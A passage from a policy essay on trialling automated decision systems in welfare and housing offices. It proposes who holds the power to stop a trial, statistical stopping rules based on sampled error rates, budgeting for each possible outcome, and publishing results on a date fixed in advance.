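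Research on regional innovation policy supports part of this criticism. Radosevic, Tsekouras and Wostner (2025) conclude that pilots and policy labs, the usual way to experiment in this field, face serious challenges. Radosevic et al. (2026), in *Beyond Pilots And Policy Labs*, argue that experiments need to be part of institutions that can coordinate the people involved, change goals over time, and connect local discoveries to a wider strategy. Their subject is economic development, but the point also applies to benefit claims, where a successful payslip reader needs a department that can change the rules on evidence. Several interviewees in the Dutch consultation made a similar point about autonomous buses, citing the switch to electric buses, which relied on a formal agreement, long-term programmes and joint investment.

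Redesigned services need testing even more than small changes do. Robodebt replaced payslips with figures that the government already held, but those figures could not show when people had earned the money. Universal Credit was a complete redesign, and the government had to reset the first attempt. LPE Project's *Innovation for Who* argues that slow, cautious public bodies may fail to adapt, and that pilots give cities some flexibility while letting them keep their power to regulate.

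A government can reconcile the two positions by redesigning the whole service and then trying it with 500 tenants in one town, from the first contact to the last payment. This single trial would replace three small pilots and test whether tenants get the right amount of money sooner. It costs more, and it may need a temporary change in the law so that agencies can share data. Small pilots still make sense for separate problems, such as unreadable photographs of documents, but an office should first ask whether the step it wants to improve is necessary.

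### What makes a decision binding

A decision point needs a named person with the power to act. In Amsterdam, the alderman for social affairs had that power and stopped the welfare model. A steering group drawn from the city, the supplier and a university is a poor substitute, because each member can wait for the others to decide. The named person should not be the one who promoted the system, or should at least answer to an independent body that can end the trial.

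The stopping rule has to be specific enough for someone outside the project to apply. Suppose the housing office regards a 2% rate of wrong decisions as acceptable and 5% as unacceptable. Each month, reviewers check a random sample of 400 decisions, and 14 or more errors count as a failure. A system with a true error rate of 2% has about a 3% chance of failing in any month, and a system with a true error rate of 5% has about a 94% chance.

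The office also has to allow for repeated checks, because over six months the acceptable system would have an 18% chance of failing at least once by bad luck. After a failed sample, the office can pause the software, give the work to caseworkers, and check another 400 of the decisions the software has already made. It stops the trial only if the second sample fails too. The chance of wrongly stopping the acceptable system over the six months then falls below 1%, while the unacceptable one still has about an 88% chance of being stopped in its first month. Some events, such as an eviction caused by a wrong refusal, should end the trial regardless of the sample results.

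A stopping rule covers only the worst results, so the office should also write down what it will do with the others:

| Result after six months | Decision | Money reserved for |
|---|---|---|
| Errors within the limit, and payments at least five days faster than in the comparison group | Expand to three more offices | A tender and the first year of operation |
| Errors within the limit, but payments less than five days faster | Change the system and run one more trial of three months | The changes and the second trial |
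| Two failed samples in a row, or one serious harm | Stop | Caseworkers, reassessing refused applications, and moving the records |

The office needs to reserve money for what follows the trial before the trial starts. If it has budgeted only for expansion, it will have no money set aside for the costs of stopping, and if it has budgeted only for the test, it will have to shut down even an excellent system when the test ends. Because only one outcome can occur, the office needs to reserve only enough for the most expensive one.

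Evaluators should publish the results on a date fixed in advance, without the minister's approval. This would have made it much harder for Australian officials to keep the results of the Robodebt pilot from the head of their department. Early publication also helps when the government changes, because the new ministers, the opposition and other cities can read the same figures. Raudla and colleagues found that Finnish experiments were more likely to survive a change of government if the opposition had taken part in the discussions, so the parties could also agree on the measures before the trial begins.

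An elected government must remain free to disagree with a trial's result. It may reject a system that met every target because it costs too much or because people object to it on principle, and it may continue with one that narrowly failed. The rule should require the government to publish its reasons by a set date. If it misses the date, the software should switch off and caseworkers should take over, so that the system continues only if someone signs for it.
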